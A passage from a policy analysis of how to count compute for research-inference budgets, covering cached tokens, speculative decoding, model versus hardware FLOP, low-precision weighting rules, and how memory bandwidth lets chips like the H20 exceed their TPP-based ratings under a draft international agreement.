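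Cached input can make an even larger difference. An agent typically sends the model its whole history with each request, followed by a little new text. To avoid processing the history again, the developer stores the intermediate results in memory. In Epoch AI's test case, each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to the 262,000 in the cache. If the developer multiplied all 263,000 tokens by the FLOP per token, it would declare 263 times as much as for the new tokens alone. The chips run only the new tokens through the model, so the rule should count only those tokens and the attention that links them to the cached ones. If the developer clears the cache and later processes the history again, the rule should count that history a second time.

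Speculative decoding creates a gap in the opposite direction. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those it agrees with up to the first mistake. This speeds up generation, but the large model does some work on guesses that it rejects. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens, the large model processes five positions to check them, and the developer gets three usable tokens on average. With 100 billion active parameters in the large model and 2 billion in the draft model, the cost is:

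5 × 2 × 10¹¹ + 4 × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.02 × 10¹² FLOP

This comes to 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per usable token, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ without the draft model. Counting only the usable tokens would miss about 40% of the arithmetic, so a rule has to specify whether rejected guesses count.

A similar question is whether to count complete answers that a developer generates and then discards. The European Commission (2025) addresses this for training data in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt. The reasoning applies well to research agents. If an agent writes 20 versions of a program and keeps the fastest, the compute for all 20 would count.

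### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

Rejected guesses and repeated work raise a more general question about what a declaration should count. Model FLOP are the operations that a computation requires, regardless of the hardware or the software. Hardware FLOP are the operations that the chips actually perform, including any repetition. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) uses these definitions, and each has its own measure of utilization:

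Model FLOP utilization (MFU) = model FLOP ÷ (peak rate × time)

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) = hardware FLOP ÷ (peak rate × time)

In training, the two differ mainly because of recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory, so a developer can delete them and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the number of operations by a third, from the equivalent of three forward passes to four.

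Whether an operation count includes recomputation can make a large difference to reported utilization. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run whose software calculated 26% utilization while the chips' own counters indicated 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and correcting it raised the figure to 33%.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of why this matters for enforcement. A developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. An inspector who sees the larger figure can't immediately tell whether the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations were repeated work or a second, secret project. The gap in this example is larger than one full repeat of the forward pass would produce, and developers can often keep it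 much smaller by recomputing only selected results. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* reports that this method gave an MFU of 41.5% and an HFU of 43.7% for a model with 22 billion parameters, and 56.3% and 57.0% for one with a trillion.

Inference has no backward pass, so developers have no reason to delete intermediate results and recalculate them for one. Baker and colleagues conclude that HFU equals MFU by default in inference. Speculative decoding, cleared caches and padding (blank tokens that bring inputs to the same length) are exceptions. In the speculative decoding example above, the chips performed 1.7 times the model FLOP, a wider gap than Scher and Thiergart's. The gap is usually smaller for inference, but rule writers can't assume it is zero.

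A budget in model FLOP would track useful output better and would not penalize a developer for repeating work to save memory, but it would depend more on the developer's own records. Scher and Thiergart point out that calculating MFU requires the number of tokens processed, whereas inspectors can measure HFU more easily from outside. For research inference, hardware FLOP seem the safer choice, since a developer could otherwise describe undeclared work as rejected guesses. The developer could also report model FLOP, so that inspectors could question an unusual ratio between the two.

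Developers also can't simply copy the utilization figures their software displays. *Planner-R1* (2025) reports that VERL, a reinforcement learning framework, measures utilization only while updating the model's weights and not while generating rollouts, so a developer relying on this figure would omit inference altogether. *Innata-0* (2026) gives two utilization figures for one training run of a video model: 25% for the main network alone, and 31% when a second, fixed network that processes the data is included. A research agent may similarly depend on a separate model to score its answers or monitor its behaviour, and a declaration should include that model's operations too.

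### Which training rules carry over

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has called on standards bodies such as NIST and ISO to work on a standard for compute accounting. Until one exists, the most detailed examples to follow are two documents on training compute. One is the European Commission's guidelines. The other is a study that Erben and colleagues wrote as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

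Both accept two methods of estimation. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by 6 for training or 2 for inference. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak rate, the duration and the average utilization. For example, the Commission estimates that one image model took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 300 TFLOP/s per chip and 50% utilization, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

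The hardware-based method needs more care when a developer has several types of chip. The Commission tells providers to average the peak rates, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all the chips have the same utilization. Suppose 1,000 H100s run at 40% of 990 TFLOP/s and 1,000 GB300s at 20% of 2,500 TFLOP/s. Together they perform 896,000 TFLOP/s, but using the average peak rate and a simple average utilization of 30% gives 1,047,000, which is 17% too high. Calculating each type separately avoids the error.

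Erben and colleagues also point out that current tools cannot measure GPU utilization separately for processes that share a chip. If research agents and paying customers use the same chip, the hardware-based method gives one total for both. The architecture-based method can divide the work between them by token count if the developer has labelled the requests correctly.

Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues justify this by saying that models trained with the same number of FLOP at different precisions differ only marginally in capability. This argument is about trained models and doesn't settle how much a 4-bit operation should count in inference.

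California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Research budgets should also count integer operations in inference, because developers often run models with weights and inputs in 8-bit or 4-bit integer formats. If a budget covered only floating-point operations, a developer could remove much of its inference from the total by switching to integer formats. California's threshold also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it measures the compute behind a particular model, whereas a research budget measures a company's activity over a period.

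For the same reason, most of the exclusions in the training rules do not carry over. The Commission's guidelines exclude evaluations, the training of auxiliary models, the recomputation of intermediate results, and exploratory research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". These exclusions make sense for estimating one model's likely capability, but they would remove much of what a research budget is supposed to limit. The phrase about humans would also cause disputes if applied to automated research, in which an AI agent may read the results of an experiment and design the next one.

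Erben and colleagues would exclude more synthetic data than the Commission does. They would leave out the inference that produces reusable training data, along with discarded branches and failed experiments. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. For research inference, the Commission's approach to discarded samples is the better precedent, since failed attempts are a normal part of research.

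The guidelines' test for ignoring attention should not carry over either. A footnote allows providers to use the simple formula if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. Taken literally, this would let them ignore attention in a model with 100 billion parameters until its context approached 1.2 trillion tokens. The footnote probably should refer to the model's width instead of its number of parameters, because the scaling-law paper that the guidelines cite for the formula compares context length with width. With that correction, the context of the 80-layer model above would have to be well below about 120,000 tokens.

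The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30%. Under that rule, a developer that declared 5% of its compute as research could have used up to 6.5%, if its figure for the total was accurate. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to estimate training compute before a run ends. A developer declaring last month's inference has logs of what it ran, so a regulator could reasonably demand more accuracy.

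### Tokens as a unit

The compute behind a token depends on the model, so a budget in tokens would be a poor measure of compute, even though companies already count tokens to bill their customers. By the simple formula, a token takes 6 billion FLOP on a model with 3 billion active parameters and 200 billion on one with 100 billion, about 33 times as many. A cap on tokens would count both the same, which would encourage a developer to use the largest model it could run. If the 30,000 agents moved to a model with 400 billion active parameters, their compute would quadruple with no change in their token count.

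Cankaya's estimate for OpenRouter shows how much the missing information matters. The service handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, which he converts to roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 100 billion active parameters per model. He says that parameter count is too high for the open-weight models of early 2026. With an average of 20 billion, the same number of tokens would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth as much.

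The amount of text in a token also varies. One model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may produce more tokens than another's from the same page. A developer could lower its declared total by adopting a tokenizer with longer tokens. Some experimental models also pass each token through the same layers several times before producing an output, so they can do more work per token without producing more tokens. The simple formula undercounts these models' operations too, unless the developer multiplies the reused parameters by the number of passes.

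Token counts are still useful for calculating FLOP. A developer could report the tokens each model processed, listing new input, cached input and output separately, and multiply them by a FLOP-per-token rate that an auditor had checked for that model. Companies may want to keep this breakdown confidential, because anyone with a model's FLOP and token counts can estimate its active parameters by dividing FLOP by tokens and halving the result.

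## How much an 8-bit or 4-bit operation should count

A budget stated in operations needs a rule for how much an 8-bit or 4-bit operation counts toward it. Depending on the rule, a 4-bit operation can count as much as a 16-bit one or only a sixth as much.

### What shorter numbers change

A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits, 100 at 8 bits and 50 at 4 bits. With shorter numbers, a chip has less data to move, and its multiplying circuits can be smaller, so more of them fit. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the GB200 works four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, and the GB300 six times as fast.

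The drawback is rounding error. A 4-bit floating-point number on these chips can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Most of a model's weights are much smaller than 0.5, so many would round to zero. Block-scaled formats avoid this by grouping the numbers into small blocks and storing a scale factor with each block.

In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, a block contains 16 numbers. Suppose the largest is 0.30. The scale factor is about 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05, so that the largest number maps to 6. A weight of 0.11 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2, and the chip treats it as 0.10. But if the largest number in the block were 3.0, the scale factor would be 0.5 and the same weight would round to zero. Because one large number can make smaller numbers in its block round to zero, smaller blocks tend to be more accurate.

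MXFP4, another 4-bit format, has blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scale factors. For the block in the example, it would use a scale factor of 0.0625 and store 0.30 as 0.25. MXFP8 has the same block size but uses 8-bit numbers, so its rounding errors are much smaller.

An NVFP4 number takes up 4.5 bits on average, including its share of the block's 8-bit scale factor. A rule based on bit length should specify whether it uses 4 or 4.5, since using 4.5 would raise the declared total by an eighth. The TPP formula uses 4, the bit length of the numbers the chip multiplies.

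Few models use 4-bit numbers throughout. When Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, it kept 16% of the linear layers (those that multiply their input by a table of weights) at 16 bits, and the attention calculations at their original precision. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes Super, a model whose expert layers use 4-bit arithmetic while its output layer and stored context use 8-bit formats. Calling a model "4-bit" is therefore not precise enough for a declaration.

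### Four ways to count

N is the number of operations, b is their bit length, and R is the chip's peak rate at a given bit length. The table applies four possible rules to 10²³ operations at 4 bits.

| Rule | Formula | Declared total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | N | 10²³ |
| Bit-length weighting | N × b ÷ 16 | 2.5 × 10²² |
| Chip-time conversion | N × R at 16 bits ÷ R at b bits | 2.5 × 10²² on a GB200; 1.7 × 10²² on a GB300 |
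| Higher of two counts | the larger of N and N × b ÷ 16 | 10²³ |

Chip-time conversion counts work as the number of 16-bit operations the chip could have performed in the same time. At its 4-bit peak of 15,000 TFLOP/s, a GB300 needs about 1,850 hours to perform 10²³ operations. In that time, it could have performed 1.7 × 10²² operations at 16 bits.

An H100 would have to do the same work at 8 bits, so the conversion gives 5 × 10²², three times the figure for the GB300, although the model and its output may be the same. Six-bit numbers cause a similar problem. Nvidia's Blackwell chips process them at the 8-bit speed and AMD's MI355X at the 4-bit speed, so 10²³ six-bit operations convert to 5 × 10²² on Blackwell and 2.5 × 10²² on the MI355X. Bit-length weighting gives 3.75 × 10²² for both.

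Peak rates also exaggerate the time developers save in practice. On a test that imitates a 20-turn agent session, Nvidia found that the NVFP4 version of Super produced 2.43 times as much output as the 16-bit version, compared with a peak ratio of four for the GB200. Dividing by the measured speed-up would give 4.1 × 10²² instead of 2.5 × 10²². A measured figure is more realistic, but it changes with the software and workload, and it would usually come from the developer.

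For a mixed-precision model, the developer has to apply the weights to each part separately. Suppose that 15% of the operations run at 16 bits and the rest at 4:

10²³ × (0.15 + 0.85 × 4 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.6 × 10²²

Dividing the whole count by four would understate this by 31%.

The average bit length of the stored weights is also an unreliable guide to the precision of the operations. The recipes Nvidia tested for Super average 4.8 to 4.9 bits per stored number, but Super uses only 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters for any one token. If 5 billion of those 12 billion were 8-bit weights used for every token, and all the model's other weights were 4-bit, the stored weights would average 4.2 bits but the weights in use would average 5.7.

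Operations are also easy to miscount in Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model. Its experts have 4-bit weights, which saves memory, but the chip multiplies them by 16-bit numbers. The export rule uses the longer of the two inputs, so these count as 16-bit operations, with no reduction for the 4-bit weights.

Attention can also account for most of the operations when contexts are long. In the earlier example of an 80-layer model with 262,000 tokens of context, attention took 8.6 × 10¹¹ operations per token and the weights took 2 × 10¹¹. If the weights run at 4 bits and attention at 8, bit-length weighting gives 4.8 × 10¹¹ per token. Treating everything as 4-bit would give 2.7 × 10¹¹, a little more than half that figure.

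### The whichever-is-higher rule

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or their total number in the format used, whichever is higher. It gives no method for calculating the equivalent. If the conversion were based on bit length, a 4-bit operation would equal a quarter of a 16-bit operation and an 8-bit operation would equal half, so the total number would be higher in both cases. A 32-bit operation would equal two 16-bit operations, so the equivalent would be higher. The rule would therefore count each operation as one in formats of 16 bits or fewer, and as more than one in longer formats. It would also count each 4-bit operation on a GB200 or GB300 as one if the conversion were based on chip time.

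The drafters' arithmetic fits this reading. They calculate that 16 H100s running at 8 bits and 50% utilization would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, which is correct only if every 8-bit operation counts in full. If each counted as half, the chips would need more than two weeks.

Without the clause, a developer could take a run out of the prohibited range by changing its number format. The draft puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the proposed limit of 10²⁴. If a developer performed the same number of operations at 4 bits, bit-length weighting would reduce the total to 7.5 × 10²³, which the agreement would allow with approval. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Under bit-length weighting, a developer could do four times as much of this training at 4 bits.

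For hardware, the draft instead defines a monitored cluster by its chips' TPP, which counts a 4-bit operation per second as only a quarter of a 16-bit one. Four GB300s have a combined TPP of 240,000, or 15.2 H100-equivalents, just under the threshold of 16. At 50% utilization, they could perform 3 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second and reach 10²⁴ operations in about 386 days.

The drafters estimated that this would take two years, based on H100s running at 8 bits. They considered a run that long "somewhat impractical", but a run of just over a year is noticeably less so. At 16 bits, the same four GB300s would need more than six years. A lower cluster threshold would fix this, as would a threshold based on each chip's highest rate in plain operations.

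A developer's best format under these rules depends on which limit it reaches first. A developer with few chips would choose 4 bits to get more operations from hardware that stays below the monitoring threshold, while one with plenty of chips but a fixed allowance of operations has a mild reason to choose 16 bits, because each counted operation is slightly more accurate. The draft applies its counting rule only to training. If the same rule applied to a research-inference budget, developers would probably keep using 4-bit arithmetic wherever it was accurate enough, since moving to 16 bits would use more chips for little benefit.

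### How much useful work survives in training

The published results for 4-bit training mostly support Erben and colleagues' view that precision makes only a marginal difference to a trained model. The table shows how much higher the training or validation loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) was with NVFP4 than with a format with more bits.

| Model | Tokens | Compared with | Increase in loss |
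|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 8-bit | under 1% for most of the run, slightly over 1.5% at the end |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% |
| 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.4% on average |

The 12-billion-parameter result comes from Nvidia's 2025 paper. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics, but it averaged 56.7% on two coding tests, compared with 59.5% for the 8-bit model. Nvidia suspects noise in the coding tests. The difference is worth checking because much of an AI research agent's work is writing code.

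The two middle rows come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, in which Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several recipes and combined the best parts of each. They kept the last 15% of the layers at 16 bits. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training went well at first but diverged after 300 billion tokens. Weaker recipes often looked better early on than the one that eventually did best, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A regulator could easily misjudge a format by testing it only on short runs.

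The largest model is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Nvidia took the model at three points in training, switched all the arithmetic to 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and compared the loss with that of the original run. The figure of 0.4% is an estimate of what a full 16-bit run would have gained, since Nvidia did not train one. Switching to 16 bits did not fix the instability that appeared later in training, so 4-bit rounding was probably not the cause.

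Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reports similar figures. Under Nvidia's 2025 recipe, the loss was 0.94% above the 16-bit result, and an improved recipe reduced the gap to 0.59%.

Closing a 1% gap in loss can take a lot of extra training. In Nvidia's comparison of 4-bit formats on an 8-billion-parameter model, NVFP4 ended about 1.5% above the 16-bit loss and MXFP4 about 2.5% above it. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If every percentage point required the same proportional increase, closing a gap of 1.2% would take about 45% more training, and closing a gap of 0.4% would take about 13% more. A 4-bit training operation would then do roughly 0.7 to 0.9 times the work of a 16-bit one. This is a rough estimate from a single model,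 and a given gap may take more training to close in a larger model late in training. Still, it is far above the 0.25 used in bit-length weighting.

Researchers have also tried to express the loss from rounding as a general law. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) describes an approach by Kumar and colleagues that treats a low-precision model as a smaller one:

effective parameters = actual parameters × f(bits per weight)

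The function f rises towards 1 as bit length increases, with diminishing returns. In one such law, going from 4 to 8 bits helps more than going from 8 to 16, so useful work does not fall in proportion to bit length.

The other laws do not support a single fixed exchange rate that a regulator could adopt. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses a much simpler kind of model and finds that integer and floating-point rounding both make the training data less effective, but only integer rounding also reduces the model's effective size. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) predicts that the best precision rises with the compute budget, contrary to earlier laws. If that is right, the proper discount for a 4-bit operation would differ between small and large developers.

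### How much useful work survives in inference

For research inference, the more relevant measure is how well a trained model performs after quantization, which represents its numbers with fewer bits. Nemotron 3.5 Super retained a median of 99.62% of its 16-bit score across 36 benchmarks after Nvidia briefly trained the quantized model to imitate the original. In earlier tests on a preliminary version, quantization alone retained 97.68%, and the additional training raised this to as much as 99.18%. Lightning, which uses 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, retained 99.24%.

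A median can hide larger losses on particular tasks. In one of the most promising versions of Super, scores fell from 76.9 to 74.5 on a multilingual knowledge test and from 19.5 to 18.6 on a test of multi-step banking tasks. The score on a scientific coding test rose from 47.5 to 49.1. Some of these changes are surely noise, but the banking result would matter if it reflected a general weakness in long tasks, where an agent has more chances to make a mistake.

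Rounding can also lengthen a model's answers. Nvidia found that 4-bit weights in the output layer did not reduce accuracy but disrupted the model's prediction of when to stop, so it kept that layer at 8 bits. In the preliminary versions that Nvidia trained further, total answer length increased by 1% to 6%. An operation count already includes this extra computation, since a model that needs 6% more tokens for a task also performs more operations.

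For most work, an 8-bit operation seems to do nearly everything a 16-bit one does, though the evidence comes more from adoption than from controlled comparisons. Nvidia's 2025 paper describes 8-bit training as widely adopted and uses it as the baseline for judging 4-bit training. Some 8-bit formats work better than others. In Super, a simple format with one scale factor for a whole table of numbers made attention less exact on contexts above 32,000 tokens, and MXFP8's smaller blocks reduced the problem.

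### Sparsity, integers and unusual chips

The sparse mode on Nvidia's chips requires developers to set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, so the chip performs only half the multiplications. For a layer that nominally takes 10²³ operations, the chip performs 5 × 10²². A budget could count either figure. Counting only the operations performed is consistent with the treatment of mixture-of-experts models, where unused experts don't count. But an auditor comparing that count with the chip's capacity would need to use the chip's dense rate. If a developer included the skipped operations, it could appear to run its chips at more than 100% of that rate.

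This applies only to zeros that the chip skips. Many models produce zeros in irregular places, and an ordinary chip multiplies by them anyway, so those operations count like any others.

Integer formats space their values evenly, whereas floating-point formats place more of them near zero. 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point operations have the same TPP score and can run at similar speeds. The theoretical result on linear regression suggests that integers may lose more of a model's capacity at the same bit length. That result is a weak basis for giving integers a separate weight in law, especially as separate weights could let developers reduce their declared total by choosing between formats.

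At the extreme, a model's weights may take only the values −1, 0 and 1. A chip can then add, subtract or ignore each input without multiplying, so a count of multiplications would be zero even though the layer does the same job. Counting two operations for each weight and input, as the inference formula does, avoids this problem.

The same approach works for some unusual chips. FuriosaAI's accelerator is designed around tensor contractions, which combine multidimensional tables of numbers, but these break down into multiplications and additions. Etched has designed a chip with the operations of one type of model built into its circuits. In both cases, a developer can count the multiply-accumulates in the model's mathematics and ignore how the chip's maker defines an operation.

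Analogue chips are harder to score. They can store weights as electrical conductances, apply the inputs as voltages and read the sum of the products as a current. The size of the weight table still gives the number of multiplications, but their bit length is unclear because electrical noise limits the accuracy. Neither TPP nor chip-time conversion has a natural value for these chips, but a plain count of operations does, provided that the developer declares the model it ran.

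### Whether to give a discount

The main argument for discounting low-precision operations is that they take less chip time and generally less energy. A total weighted by bit length is also easier to compare with capacity measured in TPP. A plain count can encourage waste, because a company with spare chips could switch its agents from 4 bits to 16 without raising its declared total, using far more electricity for a slight gain in accuracy.

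However, the discount is much too large for a cap meant to limit research. Super kept more than 99% of its median score at 4 bits, while bit-length weighting would cut the count by up to 75%. A developer that switched from 16 bits to 4 but left 15% of the operations at 16 could perform 2.8 times as many operations under the same cap. A plain count wastes chips, but that is a smaller problem because the waste doesn't produce much more research.

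A discount would also favour whoever has the newest chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C have no 4-bit arithmetic, so a Chinese developer using them could only halve the weight of its operations, by using 8 bits. An American developer with GB300s could use 4 bits and cut the weight to a quarter. Under a common cap, the American developer could perform twice as many operations. China would be unlikely to accept that in a treaty.

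A regulator could instead weight operations by the useful work they do, perhaps counting a 4-bit operation as 0.9 and an 8-bit operation as 1. This would fit the evidence better, but methods for 4-bit arithmetic have improved within a year, and the right weight may depend on the model and the task. For research inference, the correction seems too small to justify disputes over it. Counting every operation equally, with the draft agreement's surcharge for formats longer than 16 bits, looks like the better default.

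Even under a plain count, developers would have to declare their formats, because an auditor needs to know the formats to compare operations with chip time. At peak rates, 10²³ operations take a GB300 about 1,850 hours at 4 bits and 11,100 hours at 16. A developer that ran its agents at 4 bits but claimed 16 could therefore perform six times the declared number of operations in the same chip-hours. With bit-length weighting, developers would instead be tempted to claim 4 bits for work done at 16.

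## Why memory bandwidth matters for text generation

TPP and H100-equivalents leave out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from memory. Since that speed often limits text generation, a chip can generate text faster than another that scores higher in these units.

### Reading the input and generating the output

Inference has two phases, prefill and then decode. During prefill, the model processes all of its new input together. During decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

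In both phases the chip reads the model's weights from memory. During prefill it can read a weight once and use it for thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. During decode it has to read all the weights again for each new token, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle most of the time. For the language model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

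According to *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialized inference chips, memory can also slow down prefill when the input is very short (64 tokens, for example) or very long. Decode depends more on arithmetic when a chip serves many requests together.

Developers often run the two phases on different servers, as *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes. This lets them choose a different chip for each phase. If a cap measures only arithmetic, they have a reason to generate text on chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory.

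### The roofline formula

A simple formula, known as the roofline model, gives the upper limit on a chip's speed:

achievable rate = the lower of peak rate and bandwidth × operations per byte

To reach its peak rate, a chip must perform enough operations for each byte it reads from memory. The compute and bandwidth limits meet at the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. An H100 peaks at 1,980 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and reads 3.35 terabytes a second (TB/s), so it needs 1,980 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 591 operations per byte. At 16 bits it needs about 296. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives a figure of only 214 at 16 bits for the H100 NVL, a variant with slower arithmetic and faster memory.

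Suppose an H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits, for a single request. Ignoring the cached context, it reads 70 gigabytes per token and performs two operations for each byte:

3.35 × 10¹² ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 48 tokens a second

3.35 × 10¹² × 2 = 6.7 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of the 8-bit peak rate

Nvidia's H20 is a slower relative of the H100 that the company designed to comply with US export limits. Its commonly quoted specifications are a bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s and a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. (An official declaration should confirm both with Nvidia.) For the same request:

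4.0 × 10¹² ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 57 tokens a second

The H20 is 19% faster than the H100 at this task. Under a cap measured in TPP, a developer could replace each H100 with 6.7 H20s, which could generate 382 tokens a second, eight times as many as the H100.

The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but reads memory at 4.8 TB/s, so it could generate about 69 tokens a second. IFP rates the H200 about 32% above Huawei's Ascend 910C in processing power and 50% above it in bandwidth. On those figures, the 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100 in processing power but 0.96 in bandwidth.

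Storing the weights at 4 bits would halve the data read per token and raise the H100's limit to about 96 tokens a second, even though the chip has no 4-bit arithmetic. A newer chip's fast 4-bit arithmetic gives it no extra advantage while memory bandwidth limits the speed.

### How larger batches reverse the ranking

A developer rarely serves one request at a time. If a chip handles a batch of requests together, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With 8-bit weights, a batch of B requests gives 2 × B operations per byte, so arithmetic becomes the limit at these batch sizes:

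H100: 591 ÷ 2 ≈ 296 requests

H200: 413 ÷ 2 ≈ 206 requests

H20: 74 ÷ 2 = 37 requests

The table shows the maximum tokens per second for the whole batch, still ignoring cached context.

| Requests in the batch | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 69 | 57 |
| 16 | 770 | 1,100 | 910 |
| 64 | 3,060 | 4,390 | 2,110 |
| 256 | 12,250 | 14,140 | 2,110 |
| 512 | 14,140 | 14,140 | 2,110 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at a batch size of 45 requests and is 6.7 times as fast at much larger batches, which matches the ratio of their TPP scores. The H200 loses its advantage over the H100 once both reach their peak rate. TPP is therefore a good guide to generation speed when batches are large and contexts are short.

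Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to reach a chip's peak rate. If each token uses a tenth of the weights and the batch as a whole uses all of them, each weight is used for only a tenth of the requests on average. The H100 would then need a batch of about 2,960 requests, and the H20 would need 370.

The formula gives a ceiling, and measured speeds can differ a good deal from it. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) compared chips at several power limits. In its inference test at 700 watts, the H200 generated 2,418 tokens a second, 10% more than the H100's 2,191, although it has 43% more bandwidth. At the lowest power limit, the H100 was faster, generating 781 tokens a second to the H200's 572. AMD's MI300X generated 1,824 at 700 watts, 17% fewer than the H100, even though AMD's specifications put it ahead in both arithmetic and bandwidth. Neither rating would have predicted that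 result, so replacing TPP with bandwidth wouldn't make a declaration accurate.

### Long contexts

The batch calculation leaves out the cached context, which the chip also has to read for every new token. Each request has its own cache, so requests in a batch can't share these reads. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory bandwidth limits attention during decode at any batch size, and that at long contexts the cache can be larger than the model's weights.

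Suppose that the 70-billion-parameter model has the same layout as Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and 2,048 cached numbers per layer for each token. At 8 bits, the cache takes up about 164,000 bytes per token:

80 × 2,048 × 100,000 ≈ 16.4 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens

An H100 has only 10 gigabytes left after loading the weights, so it can't hold even one such context. A developer would instead split the model across a server of eight chips, which pool their memory and bandwidth. The table assumes the developer fills the remaining memory with contexts of 100,000 tokens. It leaves out communication between chips and the memory that other software needs, so real servers would do somewhat worse. The H20 figures are for the original version, which has 96 gigabytes of memory.

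| Eight-chip server | Requests held | Tokens a second | H100-equivalents by TPP | Tokens a second per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 34 | 1,450 | 8 | 180 |
| H200 | 64 | 2,200 | 8 | 275 |
| H20 | 42 | 1,750 | 1.2 | 1,460 |

The H20 server generates about 20% more text than the H100 server but counts as less than a sixth as much compute. Batching no longer reverses the ranking, because attention in this model performs only 16 operations per byte, far too few to reach the peak rate of any of these chips. By the same calculation, the H20 generates more text than the H100 at every batch size once contexts exceed about 51,000 tokens.

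The eightfold difference in the last column shows how badly TPP can undercount text generation, but it applies to one type of model and shouldn't become a legal conversion rate. A model with sparse attention or a compressed cache reads less data for each token, so the comparison would depend more on arithmetic speed.

### Whether operations per second matter more

Scher and colleagues based their H100-equivalent on operations per second because they consider it the most relevant measure of a chip. They acknowledge that high-bandwidth memory and other features are important in AI training, but write that these "matter less than the number of operations per second".

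A unit based on arithmetic seems right for training because training, like prefill, processes many tokens each time the chip reads the weights. Such a unit also suits the draft agreement's cluster threshold, which is meant to make prohibited training runs too slow to be worthwhile.

Research agents are a harder case, because the answer depends on how much they read and write. The average OpenRouter request, with 5,400 tokens of input and 600 of output, makes a useful starting point. If one chip runs the 70-billion-parameter model and handles one such request at a time, the two phases take:

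H100: 0.4 seconds to read + 12.5 to write ≈ 12.9 seconds

H20: 2.6 seconds to read + 10.5 to write ≈ 13.1 seconds

The two chips are almost equal. But if they generate text for 32 requests at a time, writing takes much less chip time per request, while reading takes as long as before. Each request then needs about 0.8 seconds on an H100 and 2.9 seconds on an H20. Scher and colleagues' view fits this work well.

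Memory matters more for agents that write long outputs and keep long contexts, and the H20's much lower TPP hardly slows it down on this work. Suppose an agent with 100,000 tokens of cached context reads 1,000 new tokens and writes 10,000. On the full eight-chip servers above, its share of server time is about 6.9 seconds with H100s and 5.9 with H20s.

This creates a gap in the draft agreement. Its monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents allows 107 H20s. Thirteen eight-chip H20 servers would fit under it and could run 546 agents with 100,000-token contexts, generating about 22,800 tokens a second in total. Sixteen H100s could run only 68 agents and generate 2,900 tokens a second. The H20s would be no better for a secret training run, so the agreement's training limits would still work as intended. But the agreement also prohibits some kinds of AI research, and a small unmonitored cluster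 could support several hundred automated researchers.

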